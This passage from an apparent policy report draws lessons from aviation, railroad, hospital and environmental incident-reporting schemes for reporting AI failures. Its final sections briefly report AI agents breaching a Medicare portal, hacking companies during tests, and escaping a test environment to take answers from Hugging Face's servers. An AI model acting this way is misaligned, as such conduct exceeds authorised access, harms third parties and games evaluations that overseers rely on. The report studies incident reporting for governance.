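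ASRS soon handled a case much like the one at Dulles. Eisenbraun describes a pilot approaching Las Vegas on a moonless night. Controllers had told him to descend to 3,500 feet at his discretion. Worried about the terrain, he asked three times for the minimum safe altitude before somebody told him it was 4,800 feet. His was the second such report to reach NASA, whereas a pilot's employer would have seen one at most. NASA told the FAA, which changed its procedures at Las Vegas.

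### From a report to a warning

The system collects reports of hazards such as one at Los Angeles International Airport, where a pilot noticed that a strip of concrete beside a runway looked like a taxiway but led nowhere, so an aircraft might turn onto it by mistake.

The ASRS form has three parts. The top is an identification strip for the reporter's name, address and telephone number. The middle has fields for facts such as the location, weather and aircraft type, and the bottom has space for the reporter's own account. People can file online or by post, and airlines can forward internal reports from their staff.

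According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days. The analysts are mostly experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. They look first for crimes and accidents, because ASRS does not protect reports about either. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, both with the writer's name attached. When Reynard was director of ASRS, he wrote in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that the staff told the writers when their reports had been passed on. The analysts also pick out urgent hazards.

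If the account is unclear, an analyst can phone the author. In 1979, about 16% of reports needed a call, and the staff reached about 70% of those authors. Analysts are not allowed to contact anyone else to check the account. This protects the author, because questions to an airline or a control tower could reveal who had complained. It also means that NASA's alerts describe alleged hazards, which recipients have to check themselves.

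When the analyst has no more questions, NASA stamps the date on the identification strip, posts it to the author and keeps no copy. A report to ASRS is therefore confidential for a short time and anonymous after that. NASA can then no longer identify the author, even if somebody demands the name, and the author holds the only proof of having reported. The drawback is that NASA cannot go back to the author if a similar report raises a new question a year later.

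The staff then de-identify the report by removing the names of people and companies and any flight details that could reveal who they are. In the public database, they often replace the airport's code with "ZZZ". They had to name the airport in the Los Angeles case because nobody could have corrected the pavement otherwise.

NASA sent a notice to the airport's manager on 19 January 2023. The airport replied that it could not remove the concrete because the concrete was part of a road tunnel. It had already painted the area green with a yellow X, but it accepted that pilots might miss the X in bad weather and promised to repaint it larger and closer to the runway. The notice was a "For Your Information" message, which NASA uses for less urgent matters. NASA sends Alert Bulletins about urgent ones and discusses selected cases with the FAA in a monthly conference call. It cannot order anyone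 to act on a notice, so the airport could have ignored this one.

Another of Koteskey's examples is closer to the position of an organisation running somebody else's AI model. An aircraft engine's valve had failed, and the person who reported it suspected a manufacturing fault that might affect other valves in service. NASA sent an alert about the engine to its manufacturer, Textron Lycoming, and to several FAA offices. The person who reported the failure did not have to prove the suspicion or negotiate with the manufacturer, which could investigate without knowing whose engine it was.

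NASA combines reports about the same event into one record. Analysts code the most informative reports in detail and put them in a public database, and NASA destroys the originals. About 7% of reports reach the online database, according to AOPA's article, so it contains a selection made by experts rather than everything pilots have reported. Some accounts also appear in the monthly newsletter *CALLBACK*. One came from a pilot who lost all sense of which way was up and recovered by trusting his instruments. Other pilots can learn from his account, although no alert could have corrected the problem.

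The person who files a report also gets a reply. In Reynard's time, the returned strip came with a letter of thanks, two blank forms and the latest newsletter, and NASA encouraged analysts to add a personal note. Reynard thought most people would stop reporting if they saw no results.

### What the FAA promises

The FAA makes two promises, which people often treat as one and call "immunity". Under the first, a federal regulation (14 CFR 91.25) prohibits the FAA from using a report to ASRS, or information derived from it, in any enforcement action, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. The FAA's policy document *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (Advisory Circular 00-46F, 2021) adds that the FAA will not ask NASA for reports or for anything else that might identify the people involved.

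The second promise is a sanction waiver, for cases in which the FAA learns of a violation from another source. The FAA may still investigate and find that the person broke a rule. It will not, however, impose a fine or suspend the person's licence if all four of these conditions hold:

1. The violation was inadvertent.
2. It did not involve a crime or an accident, or lead to FAA action showing that the person lacks qualifications or competence.
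3. No FAA enforcement action had found the person in violation of aviation law in the five years before the event.
4. The person can prove that they sent or delivered a written report to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or within 10 days of the date when they became aware of it or should have done.

Suppose a pilot strays into closed airspace by mistake and a controller sees her on radar. She reports it to NASA six days later. The FAA investigates, using the radar record, and finds that she committed a violation. She produces her stamped strip, keeps her licence and pays no fine, but the finding stands. If she strays again three years later, she will not qualify for the waiver under the third condition, however quickly she reports. She can still file a report, and the FAA is still not allowed to use it against her.

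The use restriction is a regulation, whereas the waiver appears in a circular that expressly lacks the force of law. Reynard thought that the use restriction was essential but that a reporting system could conceivably start without a waiver. The restriction ensures that a report cannot worsen its author's position with the FAA, and the waiver rewards the author for filing.

The original waiver was broader. Under FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1976), one timely report protected everyone involved in the event, even those who had not filed. In March 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, announced that he would abolish the waiver and keep only the promise of anonymity. He told Congress that in 1976 and 1977 the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots and that the waiver had blocked another 116, about a quarter of the combined total. He also complained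 that at least one airline gave its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation.

The waiver's defenders disputed how much of this damage was due to the waiver. Congressman John Burton, who chaired the subcommittee overseeing the FAA, found that about 28% of the halted actions had failed because the FAA had not asked NASA within 45 days whether anyone had reported the event, as the rules then required. NASA's managers examined about 3,300 such enquiries from the FAA and found a matching report for only 175. Most of the people the FAA was pursuing had therefore never filed a report, but Bond's complaint was about those who had. A regulator can fairly object when a pilot breaks a rule in full view of a controller and then escapes any penalty by posting a form.

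The two sides agreed on rules close to the present ones. The waiver now covers only the person who files, who must prove they filed and have a clean record. In exchange, the FAA wrote the use restriction into its regulations. Reynard judged that the FAA would eventually have ended both the waiver and the reporting system if the waiver had stayed as broad as before.

Both promises restrain only the FAA, so an injured passenger or the owner of a damaged aircraft can still sue. Because NASA returns the strip, it has no named report to hand over. This gives some indirect protection, but the person who filed the report may still have to answer questions in court. ASRS mostly avoids the problem by excluding accidents, which produce the largest claims. The events it accepts, which aviation calls "incidents", usually harm nobody and would count as near misses in AI. If a hospital's model filed an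 urgent message as routine and a patient suffered as a result, the hospital would be seeking protection for the kind of event that ASRS excludes.

### How much people report

NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) counts more than 2.3 million reports and more than 8,150 alerts since 1976. NASA usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month, although it received 8,846 in February 2026. Over the system's lifetime, NASA has issued about one alert for every 280 reports, compared with one for every 11 in the system's first quarter. Many reports describe a hazard NASA already knows about or a pilot's own slip, neither of which calls for a new alert, so the decline need not mean that reports have become less useful.

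The narrower waiver does not seem to have discouraged reporting for long. ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days, when the waiver was broader, and 8,841 a month in 2023. Part of the growth comes from online filing and from airlines that forward their staff's reports, so the change may still have discouraged some reports. Even so, a reporting system can attract many reports without protecting everyone involved in an event.

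Many people who file reports don't need the waiver. AOPA's article states that about 42% of reports have nothing to do with a violation. The other reporters may have had their licences in mind, but that motive alone is not enough to produce an honest account, and Reynard wrote that more than 70% of reports contained human errors, often the reporter's own. Reporters could be frank because NASA has kept its promise of confidentiality. According to the FAA's circular, nobody has breached the system's confidentiality since NASA took it over. In the rule for when deployers report, d, the chance that a report exposes the person who filed it, is therefore very small.

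### Why the waiver would do less for an AI deployer

The waiver mainly protects individuals who hold licences. A pilot whose licence the FAA suspends cannot work, so a form that takes half an hour to fill in can save months of income. A hospital generally has no licence to run an AI model, so a regulator has none to suspend. Its main worries are lawsuits and embarrassment, which no regulator can waive. The five-year condition would also be harder for an organisation to meet, since a hospital group with thousands of employees is much more likely than a single pilot to have a violation on its record. Other parts of ASRS are easier to apply to organisations. The use restriction applies to any enforcement action, whoever the target is, and NASA removes the names of companies as well as people.

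The waiver also has value only if the FAA might learn of the event without the report. NASA does not tell the FAA who filed a report, so a pilot who is sure that nobody else noticed a mistake has no penalty to escape. Pilots can seldom be sure, because controllers, other crews and recording equipment may have picked it up. Air Facts Journal explains that the FAA does not receive the report but usually has other information that leads it to investigate. If a penalty would cost a pilot $10,000, a waiver is worth $2,000 on average when the FAA has a 20% chance of finding out, but only $10 when the chance is one in a thousand.

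A self-hosted AI model is closer to the second case. No outside party monitors a hospital's server the way radar tracks aircraft, and the developer has no logs. An AI scheme that copied the waiver would therefore reward deployers for reporting failures that others were likely to discover anyway, and offer them almost nothing for reporting the rest. The 42% of ASRS reports that involve no violation suggest that some people will report without a reward if reporting is easy and safe. But the people who file those reports are mostly individuals who care about flying safely, and an organisation's lawyers may need a better reason to approve a report.

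### The FAA's programmes for companies

The FAA has other arrangements that fit organisations better, such as its Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, which lets an airline, repair shop or manufacturer report its own violations directly to the agency. The company has to report the violation before the FAA finds out, stop it immediately and work out a lasting fix that satisfies the FAA. If the violation was inadvertent and raises no doubt about the company's qualifications, the FAA closes the case without a fine. According to *FAA Stresses Legal Protection of Voluntary Reporting Programs* (Gilbert, 2023), the agency stressed that issues reported under its safety programmes are exempt from enforcement action.

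Under this programme, unlike ASRS, the regulator receives the report, knows which company made it and supervises the repair. A company gives up more secrecy than it would by reporting to NASA, but the FAA can make sure that somebody corrects the fault, which NASA cannot. The programme depends on companies believing that the FAA might otherwise find out about the fault. It also needs a regulator with the authority to impose a fine and the expertise to judge a fix, and a hospital with a faulty language model may not have such a regulator.

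Under the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), airline staff report to a programme inside their company. Every report goes to a committee with one representative each from the FAA, the employer and the union or other staff body, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. If all three agree to accept the report, the FAA generally takes no action against the employee, and the committee works out how to prevent a recurrence. If they reject it, the employee may face enforcement. The union's seat matters because it gives staff who distrust both their managers and the regulator a representative on the committee.

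A report to ASAP can lead the airline to change its training or procedures within weeks, and staff may report things that they might not have sent to a national body. But NASA's *ASRS*, a paper arguing for confidential reporting, points out that ASAP shares a weakness with the internal programme of 1974. A company may be tempted to suppress information that embarrasses it or helps its rivals, and other companies learn nothing unless it passes the information on. Most airlines with such programmes supported sharing their data with ASRS when NASA wrote the paper, and ASRS now accepts the reports electronically, so one report can serve both the airline and the whole industry. A hospital could share reports of AI failures in the same way if its staff had a safe internal channel and an outside body were ready to take copies.

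Both programmes rely on somebody noticing a problem. Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) instead uses data that aircraft record routinely, which analysts can search for unsafe patterns that no pilot has reported. Airlines were afraid that the FAA would use this data to punish them, but the US Department of Transportation (DOT) describes a rule that bars the FAA from using data from an approved programme in enforcement against the airline or its employees, except over criminal or deliberate acts. In return, participating airlines must give the FAA aggregate data so that it can follow safety trends.

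FOQA may be the closest parallel to self-hosted AI, because the evidence of a model's mistakes often sits in logs that nobody has read. A hospital would have less reason to avoid searching its logs for misfiled messages if doing so didn't create evidence that a regulator could use against it. But errors are harder to spot in a hospital's logs than in flight data. Airlines know what a safe descent looks like, so they can tell from an aircraft's recorder that it descended too fast, whereas somebody with medical knowledge would have to read the hospital's messages to find the mistakes.

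All of these arrangements give the government sensitive information that journalists, competitors and lawyers might request. Part 193 of the aviation regulations addresses that risk by limiting what the FAA may release. Under eCFR's *How may I submit safety or security information and have it protected*, people and organisations can submit information to an FAA programme that protects it from disclosure. They can also propose such a programme for a new kind of data, rather than wait for the FAA to do so. But Part 193 does not stop a court from ordering an airline to produce the copy in its own files.

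## What happened when other fields copied aviation

Air traffic controllers, railroads, hospitals, industrial polluters and the victims of cyberattacks have all had some form of protected reporting. Their experience bears on whether protecting people who report leads to more reports, and whether more reports make anyone safer. These are separate questions, because a scheme can collect thousands of reports that nobody acts on, and safety can improve for reasons unrelated to reporting.

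### Danish air traffic control

In 1997, Denmark's freedom of information law forced the civil aviation authority to reveal the contents of the safety reports it had received. Operators complained, and the authority received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents* (2007), a presentation by Christensen, the authority's director of quality. In the Netherlands, prosecutors took three controllers to court after a Delta Air Lines jet abandoned its take-off at Amsterdam in 1998 because a Boeing 747 was being towed across the runway. The court found the controllers partly to blame but did not punish them. Even so, the number of incident reports from Dutch controllers fell by 50%, the journalist Moxon reported.

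Neither case had a comparison group, but such large drops are hard to explain any other way. The Danish release exposed reports without penalising anyone, which suggests that losing confidentiality can be enough to deter people from reporting, although some may have feared that prosecution would follow.

Denmark changed its law in 2001. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) explains that the change required pilots, controllers, mechanics and airports to report safety problems, barred the authorities from disclosing the reports, and barred anyone from prosecuting people on the basis of their own reports. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) adds that reports must arrive within 72 hours and that the protection does not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Failing to report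 is punishable by a fine, and breaching confidentiality is also an offence. An employer may still retrain a controller or move them to other duties, but not as a punishment.

In the first year, controllers' reports rose from 15 to 980, according to GAIN Working Group E, an aviation safety group. Reports of aircraft coming too close to each other rose from 15 to between 40 and 50, so the 15 earlier reports were apparently all of this kind, and the like-for-like increase was only about threefold. Most of the other reports were of events that controllers had not reported before. Pilots' reports rose by more than 75%, but they may have started from a low base. If they had halved after 1997 and not recovered, a 75% rise would have brought them to only 88% of their earlier level.

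It is also unclear how much of the increase was due to protection, because the duty to report, the fine, the confidentiality and the immunity all began at the same time. Naviair, the company that runs Danish air traffic control, also briefed its controllers, introduced electronic forms and set up a department of investigators, who told controllers what had come of their reports. The law also made it riskier not to report. If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller has immunity only after reporting it too.

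The evidence that Danish aviation became safer is weaker. The reports showed that private pilots often strayed onto runways, mainly at one airport with a complicated layout, and the authority began a campaign against this in autumn 2002. Christensen's figures show 23 such events in 2002, 52 in 2003, and then 31, 18 and 9 in the next three years. The decline is encouraging, but the figures come from the reporting system itself, so the jump in 2003 may reflect pilots' greater willingness to report, and the later fall may partly reflect fatigue with reporting. However, the total number of reports of all kinds looked steady, averaging 3,700 a year.

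An independent study for Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic management, found that safety had improved in every respect except the rate of reporting and data sharing, according to FlightGlobal. A Eurocontrol official blamed the lack of legal protection in most countries. The study supports the view that protection matters for reporting. But because safety was improving elsewhere in Europe without more reporting, a fall in Danish incidents after 2001 would have to exceed the general European improvement before anyone could credit the law.

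### American railroads

The Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) is the most carefully studied copy of aviation's system. A railroad worker sends a report to an outside body, now NASA, which removes the names and forwards it to a review team at the worker's railroad. The team includes managers, union members and an inspector from the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the industry's regulator. The team looks for causes and proposes repairs or changes in procedure. C3RS protects the worker from discipline for the reported event and the railroad from FRA penalties.

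*Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019) followed four railroad sites for about five years each. At two of them, the share of workers willing to file a report rose from half to 83%. At Site 4 it fell from 82% to 62%, after disputes in which the railroad disciplined workers who had reported. One lost six months' work. Of the workers there who would not report, 55% said it was too much bother and 29% feared punishment.

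The effect on safety is harder to judge. The table shows changes in derailments, using the measure the evaluators considered most relevant at each site.

| Site | Measure | Before, or with little use of C3RS | With C3RS | Change | Change at a comparison site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Derailments from human error, per 100,000 cars moved | 4.85 | 2.87 | −41% | +9% (not significant) |
| 2 | Derailments from damaged switches, per month | 0.80 | 0.56 | −30% | No comparison site |
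| 3 | Derailments in the yard, per month | 3.2 | 2.6 | −20% (not significant) | No comparison site |
| 4 | Derailments from human error, per year | 3.8 | 2.2 | −41% (not significant) | −39% |

Site 4 shows why a comparison is necessary. Its derailments from human error fell by the same percentage as Site 1's, but they fell almost as much in parts of the same railroad without C3RS. Ranney and colleagues concluded that the system had made no difference at Site 4. Sites 2 and 3 had no comparison, so a general decline could also explain their results.

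Site 1 provides the best evidence that C3RS improved safety, but that evidence is not conclusive. The site started with more than twice the comparison site's derailment rate, so it had more room to improve, and it was also running another programme to reduce human error at the same time. Even after the improvement, its rate was higher than the comparison site's.

Site 2 provides the most convincing explanation of how reporting could help. When a train runs through a switch set the wrong way, it damages the switch. Crews there had sometimes tried to repair the damage themselves to avoid discipline, and a later train could derail on a bad repair. Once they were protected from discipline, they told their managers, who sent someone qualified to fix the switch. This worked without an analyst having to find a pattern in the reports. A hospital could benefit in the same way if a technician whose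 change broke the model's instructions told a colleague at once instead of quietly patching them.

Site 4 received over three times as many reports per eligible worker as any other site, but it was the only site where safety did not measurably improve. Many of its reports contained little detail, apparently because workers filed them mainly to avoid discipline, and union members did not help carry out the changes the review team proposed. The other three sites made more use of the reports they received.

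Sites 1 and 4, both run by freight railroads, left the scheme. Site 1 left despite its success because it feared that a national database would reveal its identity. Site 4 wanted to require every member of a crew to report in order to get protection, and the national unions refused. Organisations considering an AI scheme may have similar worries about a shared database, even if their staff trust the scheme.

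Later evidence is less favourable. *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System* (Multer, Safar and colleagues, 2024) found that railroads in the scheme had lower accident rates than others only in some cases and not consistently over time, and it could not rule out other causes for the difference. Only one railroad formally tracked what became of its reports. NASA took 30 to 90 days to process a report, partly because it held each one for at least 30 days to hide who had written it. When its analysts called for more detail, only 50% to 60% of the people who had written reports responded. Of 232 changes that railroads made in response to reports, about 44% were administrative, such as a notice or a new procedure, and 16% were engineering changes.

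A small scheme is also expensive per report. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing to the US government's budget office, estimates about 4,000 railroad reports and 126,000 aviation reports a year, at a contract cost of roughly $3 million for each system. That is about $750 for a railroad report and $24 for an aviation report. Airlines collect most of the aviation reports themselves and send them to NASA electronically.

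The large freight railroads agreed to join C3RS in 2023. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) describes a trial at three of one company's terminals. Workers doubted the promises of confidentiality, and many reports lacked detail. The trial was due to last only 12 months, and the company had dropped earlier safety initiatives after a year, so workers had little reason to expect this one to last. One review team found that outdated terminology was causing a safety problem and corrected it at its own terminal. The team agreed that other terminals probably had the same problem but did not propose a wider correction. United's warning about the approach to Dulles had similarly not reached other airlines.

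### Hospitals

Denmark extended the idea to medicine. Since 2004, hospital staff have had to report events that harmed or could have harmed patients, and the law protects them from penalties for doing so. Staff filed thousands of reports, but a group that included doctors, nurses and patients' representatives complained in the Danish Society for Patient Safety's *Optimisation of the Danish incident reporting system* (2016) that there was too much reporting and too little action. The national audit office had found that officials had to go through reports manually and could review only a limited share of them. In one case shown on television, staff at a nursing centre spent 20 minutes reporting that somebody had dropped a tablet on the floor.

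The group wanted to keep the protection but require reports only of serious harm, new kinds of problem and events people could learn from. It estimated that this would cut hospital reports by about 80%. The proposal is hard to reconcile with the case for collecting near misses, since most of the reports it would remove involved little or no injury. However, nobody learns from a near-miss report that goes unread. The group also doubted that anyone could find patterns among so many reports, but that objection is weaker now that language models can sort free text. Multer and colleagues suggested that NASA consider using AI to pick out urgent railroad reports.

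In the United States, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets hospitals send reports to specialist organisations and keeps this material out of most lawsuits. For *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the health department's inspector general had reviewers look for harm in the medical records of patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, and check whether the hospitals' own systems contained it. The systems had captured about 14% of the events. Staff had not considered 62% of all the events reportable, so a promise of protection would have made no difference in most of the missing cases.

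The review provides little evidence of the act's effect, because the patients left hospital in October 2008 and the act's detailed rules took effect only in January 2009. The inspector general's later report, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025), is a better test. If the two reviews used the same counting method, hospitals became considerably better at capturing harm but still missed much of it. The spread of electronic records could explain that improvement as easily as legal protection could.

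Much more complete reporting is possible in some fields. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA's systems receive reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Unlike a misfiled patient message, a bird strike is easy to recognise, often leaves a mark and is seldom anybody's fault.

### When the reporter is a company

Pilots, railroad workers and nurses report as individuals, but a deployer is an organisation, and the economics of self-reporting helps to explain when an organisation will confess. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed that a regulator can induce offenders to report themselves without weakening deterrence. An offender who stays silent will pay p·F on average, where p is the chance of being caught and F is the fine, so a regulator that charges self-reporters slightly less than that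 gives them a reason to come forward. If the fine is $1 million and the chance of being caught is 10%, the reduced fine must be a little under $100,000. The regulator also saves the cost of looking for offenders who confess.

At a 1% chance, the reduced fine would have to be below $10,000. If preparing the report costs the company $20,000, even a complete waiver is not enough. The regulator would have to pay for the report or offer something else of value. The theory also covers only fines, not the lawsuits and embarrassment that worry hospitals more.

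Kaplow and Shavell assumed that offenders know what they have done. Stefan Laube and Rainer Böhme dropped this assumption in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (2016), a model in which the law requires companies to report breaches and the authorities enforce it with audits and penalties. An audit can reveal an unreported breach, but not whether the company hid it or never noticed it, so the penalties also fall on companies that never knew about their breaches. Laube and Böhme concluded that it may be difficult to set a penalty at which the law does more good than harm. The problem would be at least as bad for AI errors, which are often harder to notice than breaches. A hospital that feared such audits might keep fewer logs.

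Environmental law provides the best evidence on how real companies behave. Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has waived or reduced the punitive part of a fine for companies that find their own violations, disclose them promptly and correct them. It can still recover any money they saved by breaking the law. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) compared facilities that used the policy with others. Facilities were more likely to disclose a violation if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement, or if the law gave them immunity for violations they disclosed. Both protection and the threat of discovery therefore seem to increase reporting by companies. The study was not an experiment, and regulators may inspect the facilities that have most to disclose, but the comparison is still much stronger evidence than a simple count of reports.

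*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared the violations that companies disclosed with those the EPA had found itself. The disclosed violations were often minor, and many concerned record-keeping. Companies may have few serious violations to disclose, or they may disclose the minor ones and withhold the rest. An AI reporting scheme could also miss serious failures, and a large number of minor reports would hide the gap.

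Toffel and Short found in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) that companies that voluntarily disclosed violations went on to comply better and pollute less. These companies were probably already trying to improve, so disclosure may have been a sign of better management and not its cause.

In cybersecurity, legal protection alone did not prevent a sharp fall in sharing through one government service. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields American companies from lawsuits when they follow its rules for sharing technical signs of an attack, such as the internet address of an attacker's machine. It also limits what regulators can do with the information. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of these signs shared through the government's automated service fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, although the legal protection had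 not changed. Much of the fall came from the withdrawal of one large participant, which shows how dependent a scheme can become on a few contributors but does not show that companies in general had lost interest. The comparison with AI failures is loose because an attacker's address reveals little about what the victim did wrong.

### A duty to report, with protection

The European Union has adopted an approach close to Denmark's. A 2003 directive required member states to set up mandatory, confidential and non-punitive reporting in aviation. Regulation 376/2014 replaced it with a single set of rules, which has applied since November 2015. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others must report listed types of event within 72 hours, usually to their employer. The employer then has another 72 hours to notify the authorities, and must analyse the event and follow up on any risk it finds. People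 can also report other hazards voluntarily.

In return, the regulation protects the people who report. Employers may not punish them for what they disclose, and member states may not start proceedings over inadvertent violations they learn of only through a report. The protection does not cover deliberate misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk, and national criminal law still applies. Copenhagen Airport tells staff that it uses the reports only to improve safety, not to assign blame or liability, and that answering follow-up questions is optional.

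Wei and Heim observe that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because fear of a fine discourages the honest accounts that learning requires. The European rules partly avoid this conflict by penalising failure to report while protecting the content of reports. A legal duty to report can also help an employee whose manager would prefer silence, since the employee can say the law requires it.

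But a duty can be enforced only when breaches are detected. Outsiders cannot see a self-hosted model's mistakes, so a duty to report them would mainly affect hospitals that already wanted to comply, along with serious cases that came to light in other ways.

The protection also has to be credible. New Zealand has required reports of serious aviation incidents and restricted their use in prosecutions, but its law also made carelessness an offence. According to GAIN Working Group E, the regulator believed this made many people hesitate to report, even though the regulator intended to act only against recklessness. In the EU, Bjørn and Grønlykke interviewed 13 airline captains for a student thesis and found that they liked the idea of fair treatment for people who report mistakes, but that it had not yet encouraged reporting as much as it could. Thirteen captains cannot represent European aviation,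 and there seems to be no study that separates the effect of the EU regulation's duty to report from the effect of its protection.

### What the successful schemes have in common

The best-supported condition is that the promise of protection is kept. Reports fell by half after the Danish disclosure and after the Dutch prosecution, and fell sharply when the FAA revoked the immunity it had offered around 1970. Willingness to report also fell at the railroad site that disciplined its reporters. Most of these comparisons follow the same group before and after a change, without a control group, but they come from different countries and industries and all show a fall. They are better evidence that breaking a promise reduces reporting than that making one increases it.

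Companies also report more when they think somebody else may discover the problem. The evidence for this is Short and Toffel's comparison of facilities, which agrees with Kaplow and Shavell's theory. This condition is the hardest to meet with self-hosted AI.

Reports improve safety only if somebody acts on them. The evidence for this is a comparison of only four railroad sites, and the one that failed differed from the others in several ways, including worse relations between managers and workers. The complaints about Danish hospitals fit the same explanation, but nobody compared those hospitals with similar ones that had acted on more of their reports.

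Other conditions are plausible but untested. The FRA's evaluators think that workers need several years to trust a scheme, and the short freight trial is consistent with this, but no railroad has compared a short trial with a long one. Although sharing lessons between organisations should prevent repeated failures, none of these studies measured how many it prevented. Companies might also report more if they received useful warnings in return, but this is a guess. Above all, none of the cases tests whether protection would persuade a company to report a serious failure that outsiders were unlikely to discover.

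## Choosing who receives the reports

Pilots reported far more once their reports went to NASA instead of the FAA, even though the FAA had already promised to waive penalties. AI has no equivalent body. A hospital that wanted to report its misfiled message could turn to the model's developer, a regulator, a public body without enforcement powers, an industry association or an independent non-profit. Most AI reporting schemes are new or not yet operating, and much of this comparison is therefore prediction.

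| Recipient | What a deployer would fear | What the recipient could do with a report | Who would pay | Whom it might come to serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Helping a possible opponent in court | Correct the model | The developer | Itself and its paying customers |
| Regulator | An investigation or a fine | Demand evidence and order a repair | Taxpayers, or fees on the industry | Its own enforcement work |
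| Public body without enforcement powers | Its report reaching an enforcement agency or the press | Warn everyone and inform standards, but not order a repair | Taxpayers | The government's priorities |
| Industry association | Competitors and suppliers learning of its mistakes | Warn members and recommend safeguards | Members | Its most active members |
| Independent non-profit | A court order for the report, or closure when the money runs out | Warn others and publish lessons | Donors, partner companies or government contracts | Its funders |

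### The developer

The developer is usually best placed to correct the model, and it has a commercial reason to pay for a reporting channel. OpenAI accepts reports of security incidents on its website, and in March OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty programme for abuse and safety risks across its products. Its policy on assigning identifiers to software vulnerabilities excludes hallucinations and other faults in a model's behaviour, which OpenAI asks people to report elsewhere. None of these is an obvious place for a hospital to report that a downloaded model sorted a message wrongly.

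The hospital may also hesitate to report the error to the developer because the two could later face each other in court. If the patient sues, the developer can argue that the hospital's own instructions caused the error, and it may be able to use the hospital's report as evidence.

Developers can be slow to pass on bad news. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes how OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's tests, and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment. Both companies had found out about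 the failures themselves rather than from a customer's report, but a developer that receives such a report would be similarly tempted to investigate first and warn other hospitals later.

Reporting a failure only to the AI's developer may not be enough, even if the developer responds quickly. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, complain that researchers often report a flaw to one developer when it affects several. They propose a Disclosure Coordination Center that would send standardised reports to everyone concerned. Their proposal is for independent researchers, but a hospital may need such an intermediary even more, because it often cannot tell which company caused the fault.

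### A regulator

A regulator can demand more evidence, order a repair and check that it was done. Those powers also make deployers reluctant to report to it. According to Fischer and Presta, the European Union's AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in insufficient and opened an investigation. It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the break-in at all, because the EU's definition of a serious incident arguably does not cover it. The investigation may be fully justified, and an office that accepted every report without question would be of little use. But a company lawyer who has followed the case will probably advise against reporting anything the law does not clearly require.

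According to Matias and Zhang, New York's RAISE Act created a single office, called DIGIT, to monitor AI incidents and enforce the law. They argue that the act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting, and they recommend making reports less burdensome to file and setting strong standards on conflicts of interest. The FAA's failed 1975 programme also combined these two roles, although it was voluntary and New York's is mandatory.

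State laws on AI incidents mostly do not cover the hospital. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours from the start of 2027, with essentially the same definition of an incident. Fischer and Presta write that no case of an AI agent breaking out of its test environment has clearly met that definition, so a misfiled message would have little chance of qualifying even if the laws covered hospitals.

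The new federal channels are for developers too. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a White House task force has asked a defence official to design a process for AI labs to flag breaches and other incidents. In October, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two security agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents, with channels for reporting near misses. Their guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. A model that files an urgent message as routine fails in a different way, by following its instructions badly.

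### SAFE, an industry association's proposal

The most detailed current proposal would give NASA's role to an industry association. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and taken test answers from Hugging Face's servers. Six days later, NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance with roughly two dozen founding members. By 4 August the alliance had more than 120 members, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), and had published a draft plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Cisco, CrowdStrike, NVIDIA, Red Hat and Hugging Face, whose servers the models had broken into, led the drafting.

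Under the draft, as described in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would have to report when an AI system:

- accesses or exploits somebody else's system without authorisation;
- breaches confidential information;
- keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission.

Members would also have to report certain near misses. A member would not be excused from reporting just because its agent had mistaken a real system for a simulation.

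A member would tell affected organisations as soon as possible, and Cybersecurity Dive reports a 72-hour limit for warning customers of a credible data exposure. The member would send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish a preliminary factual account within 30 days where appropriate, and give an update on repairs within 90 days. SAFE would look for failures that recur across members and recommend safeguards.

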